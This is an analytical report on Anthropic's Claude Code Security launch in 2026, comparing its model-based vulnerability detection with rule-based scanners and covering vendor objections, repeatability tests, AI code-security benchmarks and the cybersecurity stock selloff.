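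*Anthropic brings ‘frontier cybersecurity’ to Claude Code as cyber stocks slide* (Sawers, 2026) describes a dashboard that, at launch, listed findings in order of severity. Each finding had a short explanation, the file and line number, and a standard category such as command injection (getting a program to run an attacker's operating-system commands). If the user asked for a fix, Claude Code wrote one and prepared a commit (a packaged change to the code) labelled with the type of flaw and the file. The team reviewed and merged it like any other change, and the tool applied nothing without a person's approval.

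Much of this would be familiar to users of conventional scanners, which also report a file, a line and a category. The suggested patch was not new either. GitHub had offered fixes written by a language model for CodeQL's alerts since August 2024, according to VentureBeat. The main difference was how the tool arrived at a finding.

### How fast it worked

The launch gave the tool a reputation for finding many vulnerabilities within hours, but nobody appears to have published a measured scan time for the February version. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include one. Business Chief's *Anthropic’s Claude Code* uses the phrase "within hours", but to describe how soon security companies' share prices fell.

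Other writers compared the model with people without giving numbers. Goldman wrote that it follows leads like a junior security researcher, "only much faster". VentureBeat repeated the comparison and attributed it to Graham. In *Claude Found 500 Zero-Days. Who Patches Them Before Attackers Arrive?*, Ashley (2026) took Anthropic's core argument to be that models now find serious new flaws faster than human researchers.

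VentureBeat's article gives a figure in hours, but for an attack on a simulated water treatment plant rather than a search for vulnerabilities in a codebase. Anthropic and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, ran the test with Claude as the attacker. The laboratory's researchers estimated that Claude finished in three hours a job that normally takes several weeks.

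The Firefox work gives the best measured speeds from that period. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. It reported the first, in the browser's JavaScript engine, after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had validated and submitted that bug, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. This comes close to "many vulnerabilities within hours", but a crash isn't always a vulnerability, and the researchers don't state how long their validation took. In total they scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, roughly 430 a day. They ran the model themselves and did not use Claude Code Security.

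Anthropic eventually published a rough scan time for a later version of the product. As of December 2026, its help page *Use Claude Security* said that the first scan may take "several minutes or hours", depending on the size of the code. By then the scans ran on a different and stronger model, so the estimate may not apply to the February version. It also doesn't cover how many flaws a scan of that length finds.

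Conventional scanners are harder to beat on speed than people are. Sonar, which makes the rival scanner SonarQube, called Claude Code Security "slower" than its own product in a table that Security Boulevard (2026) republished. Sawers also thought that model-based analysis was still slower in some cases. Neither gives a measurement. Both could be right without contradicting Goldman, since a tool can be much faster than a human researcher and still slower than a scanner that only evaluates rules.

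### How the contrast changed in the retelling

Anthropic described static analysis fairly carefully. It called the method "typically rule-based", said that it matches code against known vulnerability patterns, and credited it with catching common problems such as exposed passwords and outdated encryption. It said such tools "often" miss more complex flaws, for example in business logic or access control. Anthropic left out these qualifiers in the next paragraph, where it wrote that Claude Code Security reads code "the way a human security researcher would" and catches complex vulnerabilities "that rule-based tools miss".

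Some reporters made the contrast sharper. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic's Claude Code Security* reported the company as saying that older methods "can only compare code with known vulnerabilities". Anthropic had referred to known patterns, not known vulnerabilities, and had not written "only". CRN's wording fits software composition analysis (SCA) better than static analysis. CSIS replaced "patterns" with "signatures", a term best known from antivirus software, where a signature identifies a particular piece of malware.

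Commentators disagreed about what sort of tool Claude Code Security was. Expert Insights' *Claude Code’s New Security Capabilities* (2026) placed it in the same general category as SAST. Patrick Enderby of ReversingLabs, a software supply chain security company, agreed in one of the company's articles, calling it "a smart evolution of SAST, but it's still SAST". Brian Levine, a cybersecurity consultant, suggested in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Security rollout is an industry wakeup call* (2026) that it "may be a whole different category of analysis" if the model can reason across large codebases, catch what static tools miss and do so continuously. He said this kind of analysis would depend less on "signature libraries" and more on "adaptive interpretation".

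This disagreement is mostly about terminology. Enderby and Expert Insights classify the tool by what it examines (source code before deployment), while Levine classifies it by how it reaches a conclusion, and both descriptions can be true of the same product.

More seriously, CSIS and ReversingLabs credited Claude Code Security with the 500 open-source vulnerabilities that Anthropic had announced on 5 February. Anthropic's researchers had found those before the product was available. ReversingLabs added that SAST tools had failed to catch them, but nobody had published a comparison showing this.

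### Pattern matching

Older tools do match patterns, if "pattern" includes everything a written rule can express. VentureBeat first describes CodeQL as matching code "against known patterns", but later in the same article says it performs "data-flow analysis within predefined queries" and determines whether tainted input reaches a dangerous function. The second description is the accurate one. Cycode, a security vendor, likewise described the older approach as "syntax and dataflow analysis".

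A rule describes a kind of flaw that its writer already knows about. CodeQL's query for SQL injection would report the email endpoint from the first section even though no one had ever recorded a vulnerability there. Conventional scanners therefore regularly find new vulnerabilities, as long as someone has described that kind of flaw.

Rule-based scanners can't extend their own rules. If an application receives untrusted data through a channel that no rule lists as a source, taint tracking never starts for that data. A language model can read the code that handles the channel, conclude that outsiders control the input, and trace it from there. Merritt Baer, a security executive at Enkrypt AI, described the change to VentureBeat as one "from pattern-matching to hypothesis generation". That is a reasonable summary, although a hypothesis can be wrong, and the tool then has to do extra work to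 reject it.

VentureBeat also uses the GhostScript bug to mark the boundary between Claude Code Security and rule-based scanners, stating that no CodeQL rule describes the bug. That may be true, but it reflects which rules people have written. Anthropic makes this clearer than it did at launch in a later product page, *Claude Security*, where it says traditional scanners match code against patterns "someone has already written rules for".

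### Single lines and single files

Anthropic's announcement presents understanding how components interact and tracing data through an application as things that Claude Code Security does "rather than scanning for known patterns". This wording invites readers to infer that SAST tools examine one line or one file at a time, but the announcement never states that. The later help page makes the stronger claim that the tool traces data flows across files and identifies complex, multi-component vulnerabilities that "traditional rules-based scanners cannot detect".

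The description is accurate for Flawfinder and for taint tracking in the free version of Semgrep, but wrong for CodeQL and Semgrep's Pro version, which both follow data across files. A company already using cross-file analysis in one of those tools gains much less from a language model's ability to trace data than a company using Flawfinder.

Covering "the whole codebase" can also mean either checking every file or considering everything in each file. Sonar's table claims that SonarQube covers "every line of code, every scan" and calls Claude Code Security "opportunistic". Sonar has a product to sell, but the distinction is real. A rule-based scanner applies each rule wherever it fits, so it doesn't skip files that seem unimportant, but it detects only what its rules cover.

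A model can use anything it reads, including comments, tests and the names of database columns. But it can hold only a limited amount of text at once, which CSIS lists among the tool's weaknesses, so it has to choose which files to open in a large codebase. It may connect two distant files that no rule links and never open a third. On its help page, Anthropic advises customers with large repositories to select folders to scan, and says the model can still fetch context from elsewhere. It also describes scans as "stochastic by design", meaning that two scans of identical code can give different results.

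The model may have more context for each finding, but the scanner's coverage is more dependable. A team that replaced the scanner with the model would lose some of that coverage.

### Logic flaws

Anthropic's original claim that static analysis often misses flaws in business logic and access control is consistent with how the tools work and with OWASP's guidance. Others soon made stronger claims. VentureBeat wrote of business logic and access control flaws "that no rule set covers". SOCRadar, a security vendor, wrote that rule-bound tools can flag a SQL injection pattern but "cannot reason about" privilege escalation, in which users gain rights they should not have.

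These go too far for access control, where GitHub's C# query and teams' own rules do find some missing checks.

Business logic is harder for a rule. Suppose an online shop calculates refunds like this:

```python
refund = item.list_price * quantity
```

Suppose a shop's code refunds the full price of an item bought in a half-price sale, so the customer gets back twice what they paid. The line that calculates the refund contains no dangerous function, and the customer is entitled to ask for a refund. An analyst could write a rule requiring every refund to be compared with the amount paid, but only after thinking of the flaw. A language model trained on a great deal of code and text about shops may flag the line without such a rule, because refunds usually match payments and this line ignores the price paid, which is stored in the order table.

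Eran Kinsbruner of Checkmarx, which sells an established competing scanner, told ReversingLabs that static rules often lack the nuance to interpret "developer intent or complex business logic", and that models are especially valuable for finding subtle logic flaws.

At launch, though, Anthropic published almost no evidence of how well Claude Code Security finds such flaws. The only count in the announcement, the 500, came from a search for memory corruption. Anthropic also wrote that it had found Claude "extremely effective" at securing its own systems, but gave no figures. The closest independent evidence was still Semgrep's trial of an older model, in which most of the model's reports of insecure direct object references were wrong.

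### Why wider context helps with access control

The email endpoint shows what a model gains from reading more than one function. By itself, `update_email()` is ambiguous. It takes a user number from the form and changes that user's address, which would be correct in a tool for support staff. Now suppose that the model finds this function in another file of the same application:

```python
@app.post("/profile/phone")
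@login_required
def update_phone():
    user_id = request.form["user_id"]
    if user_id != current_user.get_id():
        abort(403)
    save_phone(user_id, request.form["phone"])
```

Here the code compares the number from the form with the logged-in user's own and rejects the request if they differ. The two functions do nearly the same job, so the missing comparison in `update_email()` looks like an oversight. The case for an oversight is stronger if ten similar functions contain the check and one doesn't. The model has inferred a rule about ownership from how the rest of the application behaves, without being given one.

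Context can also clear a function of suspicion. The application might contain this instead:

```python
@app.before_request
def check_owner():
    user_id = request.form.get("user_id")
    if user_id and user_id != current_user.get_id():
        abort(403)
```

The framework runs this code before every request, so nobody can change a stranger's email address, even though `update_email()` itself is unchanged. A tool that analyzes only the endpoint would report a false positive. A rule-based scanner could avoid this only if someone had configured it to recognize `check_owner` as an ownership check. A model that opens the right file can infer what `check_owner` does, so context can improve both precision and recall.

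The inference depends on the application being mostly correct. If none of its functions compares the user numbers, the code contains no correct example from which to infer the rule. The model must then rely on what similar applications usually do, which is weaker evidence because this application may be unusual.

### What the source code cannot show

Claude Code Security has more context than a rule-based scanner but less than the people who run the application, because a model can't learn what the owners want from code if they never wrote it down. Code that lets any user edit another's entries may be intended in a family calendar but would be a serious breach in a medical system. When the code and its comments fit both intentions, a human reviewer would ask a colleague, while an automated scan can only guess or report low confidence. CSIS makes a similar point when it lists the lack of "deep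 contextual awareness" among the tool's limits, although the product is commonly described as the scanner that understands context.

The rest of the missing information concerns where the program runs. CSIS lists system configuration, authentication processes, infrastructure and user behaviour as common causes of security failures that source code analysis can't observe. For the email endpoint, a gateway in front of the application might already reject any request whose user number doesn't match the session. The company might have restricted the endpoint to an office network or switched it off last year. The files a scanner reads may not record any of this.

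Facts about how a program is deployed can change a flaw's severity rating as well as the verdict on it. Under the severity scale in Anthropic's December help page, a flaw is critical only if anyone can exploit it over the network without logging in, with no action by a victim and no special conditions, and can then both read and change data. If the attacker must log in first, the highest possible rating is "high". Two companies running identical code could therefore correctly give the same flaw different ratings if only one has put the program behind a separate system's login page.

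By then Anthropic had given users a place to supply these facts. The later version keeps a threat model for each project, which describes who might attack the software and how. Users can add how they deploy the code, who can reach it and which risks they have accepted. Claude writes the first draft from the code. Anthropic warns on its help page that the draft can therefore miss "deployment context" and leaves the customer's team to correct it.

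## What security vendors said the tool does not replace, February and March 2026

After the launch, security companies pointed out other gaps besides missing deployment context. Snyk, Veracode, Cycode, Checkmarx and Rapid7 all published replies with much the same conclusion, that Claude Code Security is a real advance but customers still need the replying company's own products and services. Some of their arguments concern the difference between detection by written rules and detection by a model's judgement. Others concern services sold around a scanner, such as dashboards, repair workflows and monitoring, which customers would need just as much if a language model did all the scanning.

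### Repeatable results

Three days after the launch, Snyk's *Claude Code Security* (2026) compared model reasoning to a research assistant and deterministic validation to a gatekeeper. Snyk, which sells a rule-based scanner, argued that nobody can expect a probabilistic model to guarantee compliance. Veracode, which sells SAST, SCA and DAST, wrote that finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure need reproducible scans and auditable reports. Sonar made a similar complaint and called the new product a "spot-checking tool". Cycode's chief executive wrote in *Anthropic Made AppSec the Center of Cyber, and It Needs to Be* that a company can't tell an auditor "the AI found it sometimes".

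A language model's output varies because the model writes in small pieces and picks each piece at random from a set of likely candidates. During a scan, these random choices determine which file the model opens next and whether it follows up a suspicion. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the model pick the most likely candidate more often. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on penetration testing with language models, explains why this helps less than one might expect. If each decision has at most a 99% chance of coming out the same way twice, two runs of 100 decisions each have at most a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of taking the same route, and two runs of 500 have less than a 1% chance. Different routes can still lead to the same finding, so the reports vary less than the routes do.

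Repeated model-based scans still vary a good deal. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten runs of the same scan on one version of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but comparing these totals would not show how much the findings themselves differed. The runs produced 243 different findings in all, of which only 56 appeared every time and 55 appeared once.

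Snyk later measured how much Claude models' findings varied between runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and effort setting on the same ten small JavaScript applications, running each five times with the same prompt. They used the output of Snyk's own scanner as the reference. Of the 158 model findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that only a model reported, 80 appeared in a single run and 22 in all five. The variation depended heavily on the model. Opus 4.6, which powered Claude Code Security at launch, produced only five of these extra findings at its medium setting, and all five appeared in at least two runs. Sonnet 4.6 at the same setting produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run. The test used a plain prompt without Claude Code Security's verification step, so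 it doesn't show how much the product's own reports varied.

Such variation is awkward for auditors. For a SOC 2 report, which Cycode mentions, an outside auditor assesses how a service company protects its customers' data. The auditor often has to establish that a safeguard worked throughout a period of months, and does so by examining evidence from a sample of releases. With a rule-based scanner, the auditor can rescan the code of one release and expect the recorded result. If a model's second scan lists a flaw that the first one lacks, the auditor can't easily tell whether somebody removed the finding from the first scan's results or the model analyzed the code differently the second time.

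Repeating a scan exactly also takes some care with conventional tools. *How Well Do SAST Tools Work Across Languages?* (2026) cites research in which different versions of the same tool gave significantly different results, so to do so a company has to keep the old version and its rules. Auditors already accept evidence that nobody can reproduce exactly. For example, payment-card rules require penetration tests, even though two human testers rarely write the same report. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, published an article stating that Claude Code Security "can replace or coexist with any static code analysis tool".

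Of all the vendors' arguments, this one does the most to defend rule-based detection itself. It doesn't show that the repeatable result is right, though, and two of the applications in Snyk's test illustrate the difference. In one, a function with the name `dbQuery` only writes its text to a log and returns an empty list. The models reported SQL injection there in all 25 runs, although the program never executes the text, and Snyk's scanner correctly stayed silent. In the other, the program really does build a database command by joining strings:

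```js
db.prepare("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + id).all()
```

All 25 runs reported this line, while Snyk's scanner missed it every time. Tal and colleagues call the miss a likely gap in their product. An auditor who repeated Snyk's scan would get the same wrong result, even with complete records of the scan.

### Dependencies, cloud settings and running systems

A second group of objections concerns what a source code scan leaves out. Veracode lists third-party components, cloud configuration, weak identity boundaries and badly managed secrets in the build pipeline.

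When somebody publishes a flaw in a third-party library, an SCA tool finds every affected program by comparing names and versions, without analysing how the code behaves. A language model has no information about a flaw published after its training unless someone supplies it. With that information, the model may explain the flaw very well, but Veracode points out that explaining a flaw is different from managing the risk across hundreds of repositories.

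The objection is sound, but it also applies to Veracode's static analyser, which reads source code too and can't see how a customer has set up its cloud accounts. Veracode also lists broken authorization models as a problem beyond "code bugs". Some of those are design mistakes that no scan of the code will reveal. Others, like the email endpoint's missing ownership check, are visible in the code, and Anthropic had advertised its tool for finding that kind of flaw.

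In Rapid7's *Claude Code Security and the AI Market Reaction* (2026), Laura Ellis writes that attackers exploit misconfigurations, excessive permissions and gaps in identity controls, all of which lie outside the code repository. Rapid7 has less to lose from the tool than the scanner vendors do, since much of its business is detecting and responding to attacks on live systems. Ellis also concedes more than those vendors, arguing that application vulnerabilities often belong to known classes with predictable causes and that in such "bounded problem spaces, displacement is real".

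George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, made the same distinction. CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs on a company's laptops and servers and looks for attacks in progress. SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that Kurtz asked Claude to build a replacement for Falcon and published its refusal on LinkedIn. The stunt proves little, because whether a chatbot will rebuild a large product in one conversation has no bearing on competition between companies. Kurtz's main point, which Sawers quotes, was that Claude Code Security competes "more directly with static analysis tools" than with CrowdStrike, because it examines code before anyone deploys it. He is right, and his point implies that companies selling static analysis do face competition from the tool.

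Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, said on an earnings call that he was "confused why the market is treating AI as a threat" to cybersecurity. Palo Alto Networks (2026) held the call on 17 February, three days before the launch of Claude Code Security, so he can't have been responding to it. Journalists nevertheless often quoted him alongside Kurtz, and SecureWorld wrote that he "echoed the sentiment". Share prices of software companies had already been falling over fears about AI, and Arora was answering an analyst who asked whether the worries resembled those of 2018 and 2019, when companies were moving their security to the cloud.

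Arora gave two reasons, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO*. The first is that security companies train their systems on private data about attacks on their customers, which a general language model lacks. The second is that models are too inaccurate. He said they don't threaten the business of delivering security until they reach "99.9-percent accuracy". He was talking mainly about security operations, where a system may sort a million events a day and an error rate of 0.1% means a thousand mistakes daily. Applied to code scanning, that standard would also rule out the established tools, because 15 to 20% of their reports are false and developers tolerate it.

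### Fixing what the scanner finds

Snyk wrote in its longer reply that "finding vulnerabilities has never been the hard part". It described a cycle in which a tool finds a flaw, the security team assesses it and opens a ticket, and a developer looks at the ticket weeks later. The developer has to understand code that somebody else may have written, and the attempted fix may introduce a new problem. The team then scans again, and a better scanner only adds more tickets to the queue.

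Chris Hughes, who writes the newsletter Resilient Cyber and was not speaking for a scanner company, agrees. More than 48,000 entries joined the public CVE catalogue in 2025, and the yearly number has risen by about 490% in a decade. According to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, organisations take around 55 days after a patch is available to fix half of the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and nearly 10% are still open at the end of the year. Hughes blames incentives more than technology, because companies measure engineering managers by how much their teams ship, and the people who make repairs are also needed to build new features.

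Most of these figures concern a different job from the one Claude Code Security does. A CVE usually concerns a published product, and the 55 days measure how long customers take to install a fix that the supplier has already written. A flaw in a company's own web application normally has no CVE and no supplier to write the patch. The comparison still supports Hughes in one respect. If half of the known, exploited vulnerabilities stay open for 55 days even with a patch available, a tool that writes patches will remove only part of the delay, because someone still has to test, approve and release each patch.

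The argument fails as a defence of rule-based scanning, though, because it applies equally to Snyk's own scanner. If finding flaws is easy and fixing them is hard, a customer has no reason to prefer one method of finding them. The argument also favours Anthropic, whose tool already offered a patch with each finding. Snyk acknowledges this when it writes that the real breakthrough is a model that understands code well enough to repair it. Snyk's own repair command, `/snyk-fix`, likewise uses a language model, which may be Claude, to fix the flaws that Snyk's rules find.

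Detection also affects the length of the queue, because every false report takes time away from real ones. Hughes cites research in which language models filtered out 91 to 98% of the false positives from conventional scanners. He considers this combination the most promising. It would keep the scanners' rules but let the model decide which findings developers see.

Cycode, which sells a platform for managing findings from many tools, quotes a large customer as saying, "We don't need a better scanner." The customer wanted one reliable record of all its security problems. That is a good reason to buy a platform, and it applies whether rules or a model produced the findings.

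### When the model writes the code

Snyk's sharpest objection was that the models now finding vulnerabilities also create them. Its main evidence was BaxBench (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can write secure server applications. It combines 28 application descriptions with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. One task is to write a calculator service. The testers start the finished program and send it ordinary sums, then send it input that contains program code. If the model passed the input to `eval` as a shortcut, the service does the sums correctly but also runs the attacker's code. A solution counts as correct and secure only if it passes every functional test and no attack succeeds.

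Snyk reported in February 2026 that 62% of the solutions from "even the best models" were incorrect or insecure, and Hughes repeated the number. It fits the original paper of early 2025, in which the best of 11 models got 37% of the tasks right, but it was out of date by February 2026. Snyk states in the next sentence that Claude Opus 4.5 produced correct and secure code 56% of the time, so it failed 44% of the time.

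*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives leaderboard values in which 86% of Opus 4.5's solutions worked and 56% were also secure. The remaining 44% includes programs that don't work. Of the working programs, about 65% withstood the attacks and 35% did not, which is still a poor result for code that anyone on the internet can reach.

Snyk then applied the benchmark to patches, arguing that because Claude Code Security's fixes are AI-generated code, each has "a coin-flip chance of introducing a new vulnerability". The benchmark doesn't support this, because BaxBench measures whole applications written from scratch, with no mention of security in the instructions. A patch may change three lines, and it is written to remove a known flaw. A version of the benchmark in which the prompt names the weaknesses to be tested is closer to this situation. In that version,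 69% of Opus 4.5's solutions were correct and secure, and about 85% of the working ones were secure.

Farinha's own experiments support this. When he gave Opus 4.5 general security requirements, chosen without knowledge of the tests, the secure share of its working programs rose from 17 of 26 to 18 of 21. The number of programs that were both correct and secure hardly changed, because the stricter code failed more functional tests. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, so it rejected the test's password, `pass1`. The samples are small and the requirements come from Farinha's own manual, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With no security instructions, the newer Opus 4.7, working inside Claude Code, got 16 of 28 tasks right in one framework and 18 of 28 in another, which is not clearly better than Opus 4.5.

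A harder benchmark shows more progress. Endor Labs, which sells a security add-on for coding agents, has agents do real work in existing Python projects, on code that developers once had to change to fix a vulnerability. The instructions ask for good security practice but don't mention the flaw. Hidden tests check whether the resulting code has it. The following scores come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), except those for September, which come from Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026).

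| Agent and model | Tested | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The objection was therefore stronger in February than Snyk's figures suggested, at least for difficult work in existing code. It had weakened considerably by September, but more than half of the patches that passed every functional test still contained the flaw.

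*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task that shows why ordinary tests miss some security flaws. The old code in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, served the error log as a plain file at a web address. The server doesn't check who requests plain files, so anyone on the network could read the log. A test that requests the log and receives it passes with or without a login check. Fable 5.1 found the problem while reading the file-serving code and was the only model on the board to fix it.

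Results from other vendors are less encouraging. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, the best of 11 new models passed 68% of the security tasks, and the average over more than 100 models in four years was 56%, with no improvement. Snyk also cited an analysis by Sonar, which found 55% more vulnerabilities in code from Opus 4.6 than in the same amount of code from earlier versions. But in Endor Labs' tests, Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on security. The companies measured different things on different tasks, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a buyer should not rely on any one of them.

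All this evidence supports an independent check on code that a model writes. Varun Badhwar, the chief executive of Endor Labs, argued that a model reviewing its own work brings the same blind spots to the review, as Hughes reports. But the check doesn't have to consist of written rules. Snyk based its case for a deterministic re-scan on BaxBench, a benchmark that uses working attacks to judge solutions. Vero and colleagues considered using static analysers for this and decided against them, because such tools raise false alarms, miss real flaws and overlook some classes of flaw entirely.

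How much a re-scan helps depends on the flaw. If a model repairs the SQL injection in the email endpoint, a taint rule can confirm that untrusted input no longer reaches the database command. If the model adds a faulty ownership check, the same rule reports nothing, as it did before the patch, so someone has to read the patch or try the attack. Haynes assumes half an hour per patch at $100 an hour, which puts the cost of reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working patches at $7,800. Generating them cost $672, including the failed attempts.

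### Gates, dashboards and the cost of every scan

Veracode separates "intelligent review from systematic enforcement". A company can enforce a security policy with a policy gate, which automatically scans every pull request and blocks the merge if the result breaks a rule, such as one against new high-severity flaws. Checkmarx's *AI Code Needs AI Security* adds that large companies need consistency and control "across thousands of developers and millions of lines of code". Checkmarx sells a platform with policy enforcement and compliance reports, and it contrasted its finished product with Anthropic's limited preview.

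Much of what the vendors listed is ordinary software that could work with any scanner. A dashboard can collect findings from 1,000 repositories, assign each to an owner and show whether the total is falling, regardless of how the scanner found them. Anthropic had not yet built the features the vendors described, but a later version of its tool can block merges.

Rules have one advantage in gates, because gates depend on repeatability. If the model reports a flaw in half of its scans, the gate stops the pull request half the time. If the developer may repeat the scan twice after a failure, the chance that at least one of the three scans lets the flaw through is 7 in 8. Repeating a failed check is normal practice when checks are unreliable. Danny Allan, Snyk's chief technology officer, had raised the problem about `/security-review` in August 2025. StackHawk's *Claude Code Security Evolution*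 quotes his worry about "nondeterministic mechanisms being your deterministic guardrails". A team can limit the damage by recording every finding and requiring a person to dismiss it, so that a later clean scan doesn't cancel an earlier warning.

Cost is the other difficulty. Cycode argued that running a large model on every change, for thousands of developers, quickly becomes expensive, but gave no numbers. In Snyk's repeatability test, one scan of a small sample application cost between $0.06 and $0.36, depending on the model and its setting, and took 27 to 95 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds for Snyk's scanner. At those prices, 10,000 scans a month would cost roughly $630 to $3,600. A large company could easily afford that, but its repositories are far bigger than the samples, and the price rises with the amount of code the model reads.

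Snyk said its researchers use language models to look for new kinds of vulnerability. When they find one, they write a deterministic rule for it and send the rule to every customer. The rule then checks every change in the same way, with less computation than running the model again. Rules would therefore remain useful even if models became much better at finding flaws. This method works only for flaws that a general rule can express, which excludes a refund calculated from the wrong price or a flaw in an ownership check specific to one application.

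The vendors largely accepted that the field is moving toward AI-based analysis. Checkmarx wrote that the launch points to a long-term shift "toward reasoning-based, AI-native analysis" and that traditional static scanning is not sufficient when AI writes much of the code. Cycode's chief executive went further, calling AI-powered scanning "a commodity capability" and arguing that his company's advantage lies in its data on how each customer's code, pipelines and running systems fit together. Both companies were making a case for their own platforms, but neither claimed that written rules would remain the best way to find vulnerabilities.

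The AI companies have not claimed that their tools make rules unnecessary. OpenAI tells customers that its scanner, Codex Security, does not replace SAST, according to Veracode's *Why Claude Mythos Changes AppSec Research, Not Your Scanning Stack*. In documentation current in December 2026, Anthropic advises users of its Claude Security plugin to run it alongside static analysis and dependency scanning.

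## What analysts and practitioners expected it to displace, and the risks they saw

Investors reacted before most vendors had responded. On Friday 20 February 2026, the day of the launch, CrowdStrike closed almost 8% lower and Cloudflare just over 8% lower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). Okta and SailPoint, which sell access management software, fell 9.2% and 9.4% (Bloomberg's figures, in Gizmodo's *Obedient Traders Respond to Claude Code Cybersecurity Plugin by Selling Cybersecurity Stocks*). JFrog, whose products manage software components, lost nearly a quarter of its value. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund of cybersecurity stocks, dropped 4.9% to its lowest point since November 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet* (2026).

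Prices fell again on Monday 23 February. CSIS puts that day's losses at around 11% for CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler and roughly 6% for Okta, while Asianet Newsable's *Datadog, Zscaler Lead Fresh Software Stock Selloff As AI Fears Return* reports a 10% loss for CrowdStrike. Many accounts quote Friday's or Monday's figure without a date, so CrowdStrike's reported loss ranges from 7% to 11%. The 7% figure comes from a table of losses measured from Friday's opening price, which excludes any overnight fall.

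Barclays said Friday's selloff in cybersecurity stocks "seems incongruent" and that Claude Code Security didn't compete with any company it covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). CSIS reports that the shares rebounded over the following days. It adds that investors were already nervous because a legal plugin for Claude had set off a fall of nearly 4% in a software share index earlier in the year.

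The share prices are a poor guide to what the tool might replace. CSIS names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck as the companies with the most to lose, and none of them is publicly traded.

### A good-enough scanner in a subscription

The market research firm Forrester made the most developed case that the tool threatened scanner vendors. Its *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* bases this argument on how large companies buy software. Amazon and Microsoft had earlier built security products into cloud services and licences that customers were already paying for. When a separate security contract came up for renewal, the vendor had to justify its price against a product that seemed to cost nothing extra. Forrester expected Anthropic to do the same to code scanning, where some customers pay six-figure sums for rule-based tools. A bundled scanner only has to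 be good enough, not better, and Forrester thought finance chiefs would notice this before security chiefs did.

Suppose a company pays $150,000 a year for a scanner that finds 100 real flaws, or $1,500 per flaw. If its AI subscription now includes a scanner that finds 80 of them, the separate contract adds only 20 flaws, at $7,500 each, and someone will propose cancelling it. But if only 40 of the 80 flaws the bundled scanner finds are among the original 100, the contract still adds 60, at $2,500 each. A vendor's risk of losing the contract therefore depends on how much the two kinds of tool overlap in what they find, which nobody had measured for Claude Code Security in February.

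Forrester thought that customers' distrust of AI-written code was holding back sales of Claude Code, and that Anthropic meant the scanner to reassure them rather than to take over the application security market. If anything, this motive makes the threat to security vendors more serious, because a company that earns its money from the coding tool can afford to charge little for the scanner.

Google's $32 billion purchase of the cloud security company Wiz can support either side. Forrester lists it among its examples of large platforms absorbing security. Chris Hughes of Resilient Cyber takes it as evidence that specialists do well, because customers bought Wiz's product even though every big cloud provider already had its own monitoring. Wiz grew despite competition from free tools and then became part of a platform, which is roughly what Forrester predicts for successful niche products.

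Bundling was also still mostly a prospect. The February tool was only a limited preview, and each scan costs money. Forrester's *The Future Of AppSec May Be Autonomous*, a later article based on answers from 31 application security vendors, reported that doubts about trust, value and pricing were holding back adoption of AI features. Security teams were wary of giving such features access to private code. The respondents were sellers, so this is second-hand evidence of what buyers think.

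### Which products were exposed

Forrester and CSIS largely agreed on which products were at risk. Both named application security posture management (ASPM) tools, which collect findings from many scanners and rank them.

| Product | Forrester | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| SAST | exposed | exposed |
| SCA | exposed | exposed |
| ASPM | exposed | exposed |
| Triage by hand | not listed | less demand for analysts |
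| DAST | not listed | likely to grow |
| Detecting attacks on running systems | fell by contagion | unaffected |
| Identity management | fell by contagion | insulated |

Forrester used "contagion" to mean that investors sold shares in companies whose products do a different job, noting that "Okta does not repair injection flaws". CSIS expected DAST to gain because it can reveal configuration and deployment problems that source code doesn't show.

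SCA is the doubtful entry because Veracode had argued that a source code scan can't handle third-party components. Forrester's argument doesn't depend on whether it can, though. Looking up version numbers in a public list is a fairly simple feature, and a platform could add it to the bundle without using a language model. CSIS gives no such reason and only calls SCA a technique adjacent to SAST.

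It is also doubtful that Claude Code Security will displace application security posture management (ASPM) products, because they don't find flaws, and a better way of finding flaws doesn't replace what they do. Hughes reports that James Berthoty of the analyst firm Latio thought Anthropic's launch lacked the workflow and governance features that large companies need.

Venture in Security's *Anthropic won't kill cyber, but it will kill some companies* expected standalone SAST scanners to fade away while most other kinds of security grew. It reasoned that whoever supplies the tool that writes the code can also take over testing and securing it. Several scanner companies had publicly welcomed the launch, and Endor Labs titled its own post *Anthropic just validated that AppSec is the biggest opportunity in cybersecurity*. The Venture in Security author doubted that anyone inside these companies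 really believed the launch was good for their business, but admitted to being no expert in application security. BISI's *Claude Code Security and the Future of AI-Driven Cybersecurity* was more moderate, expecting thinner profit margins and disruption mainly in static analysis, with AI tools becoming one standard layer among several.

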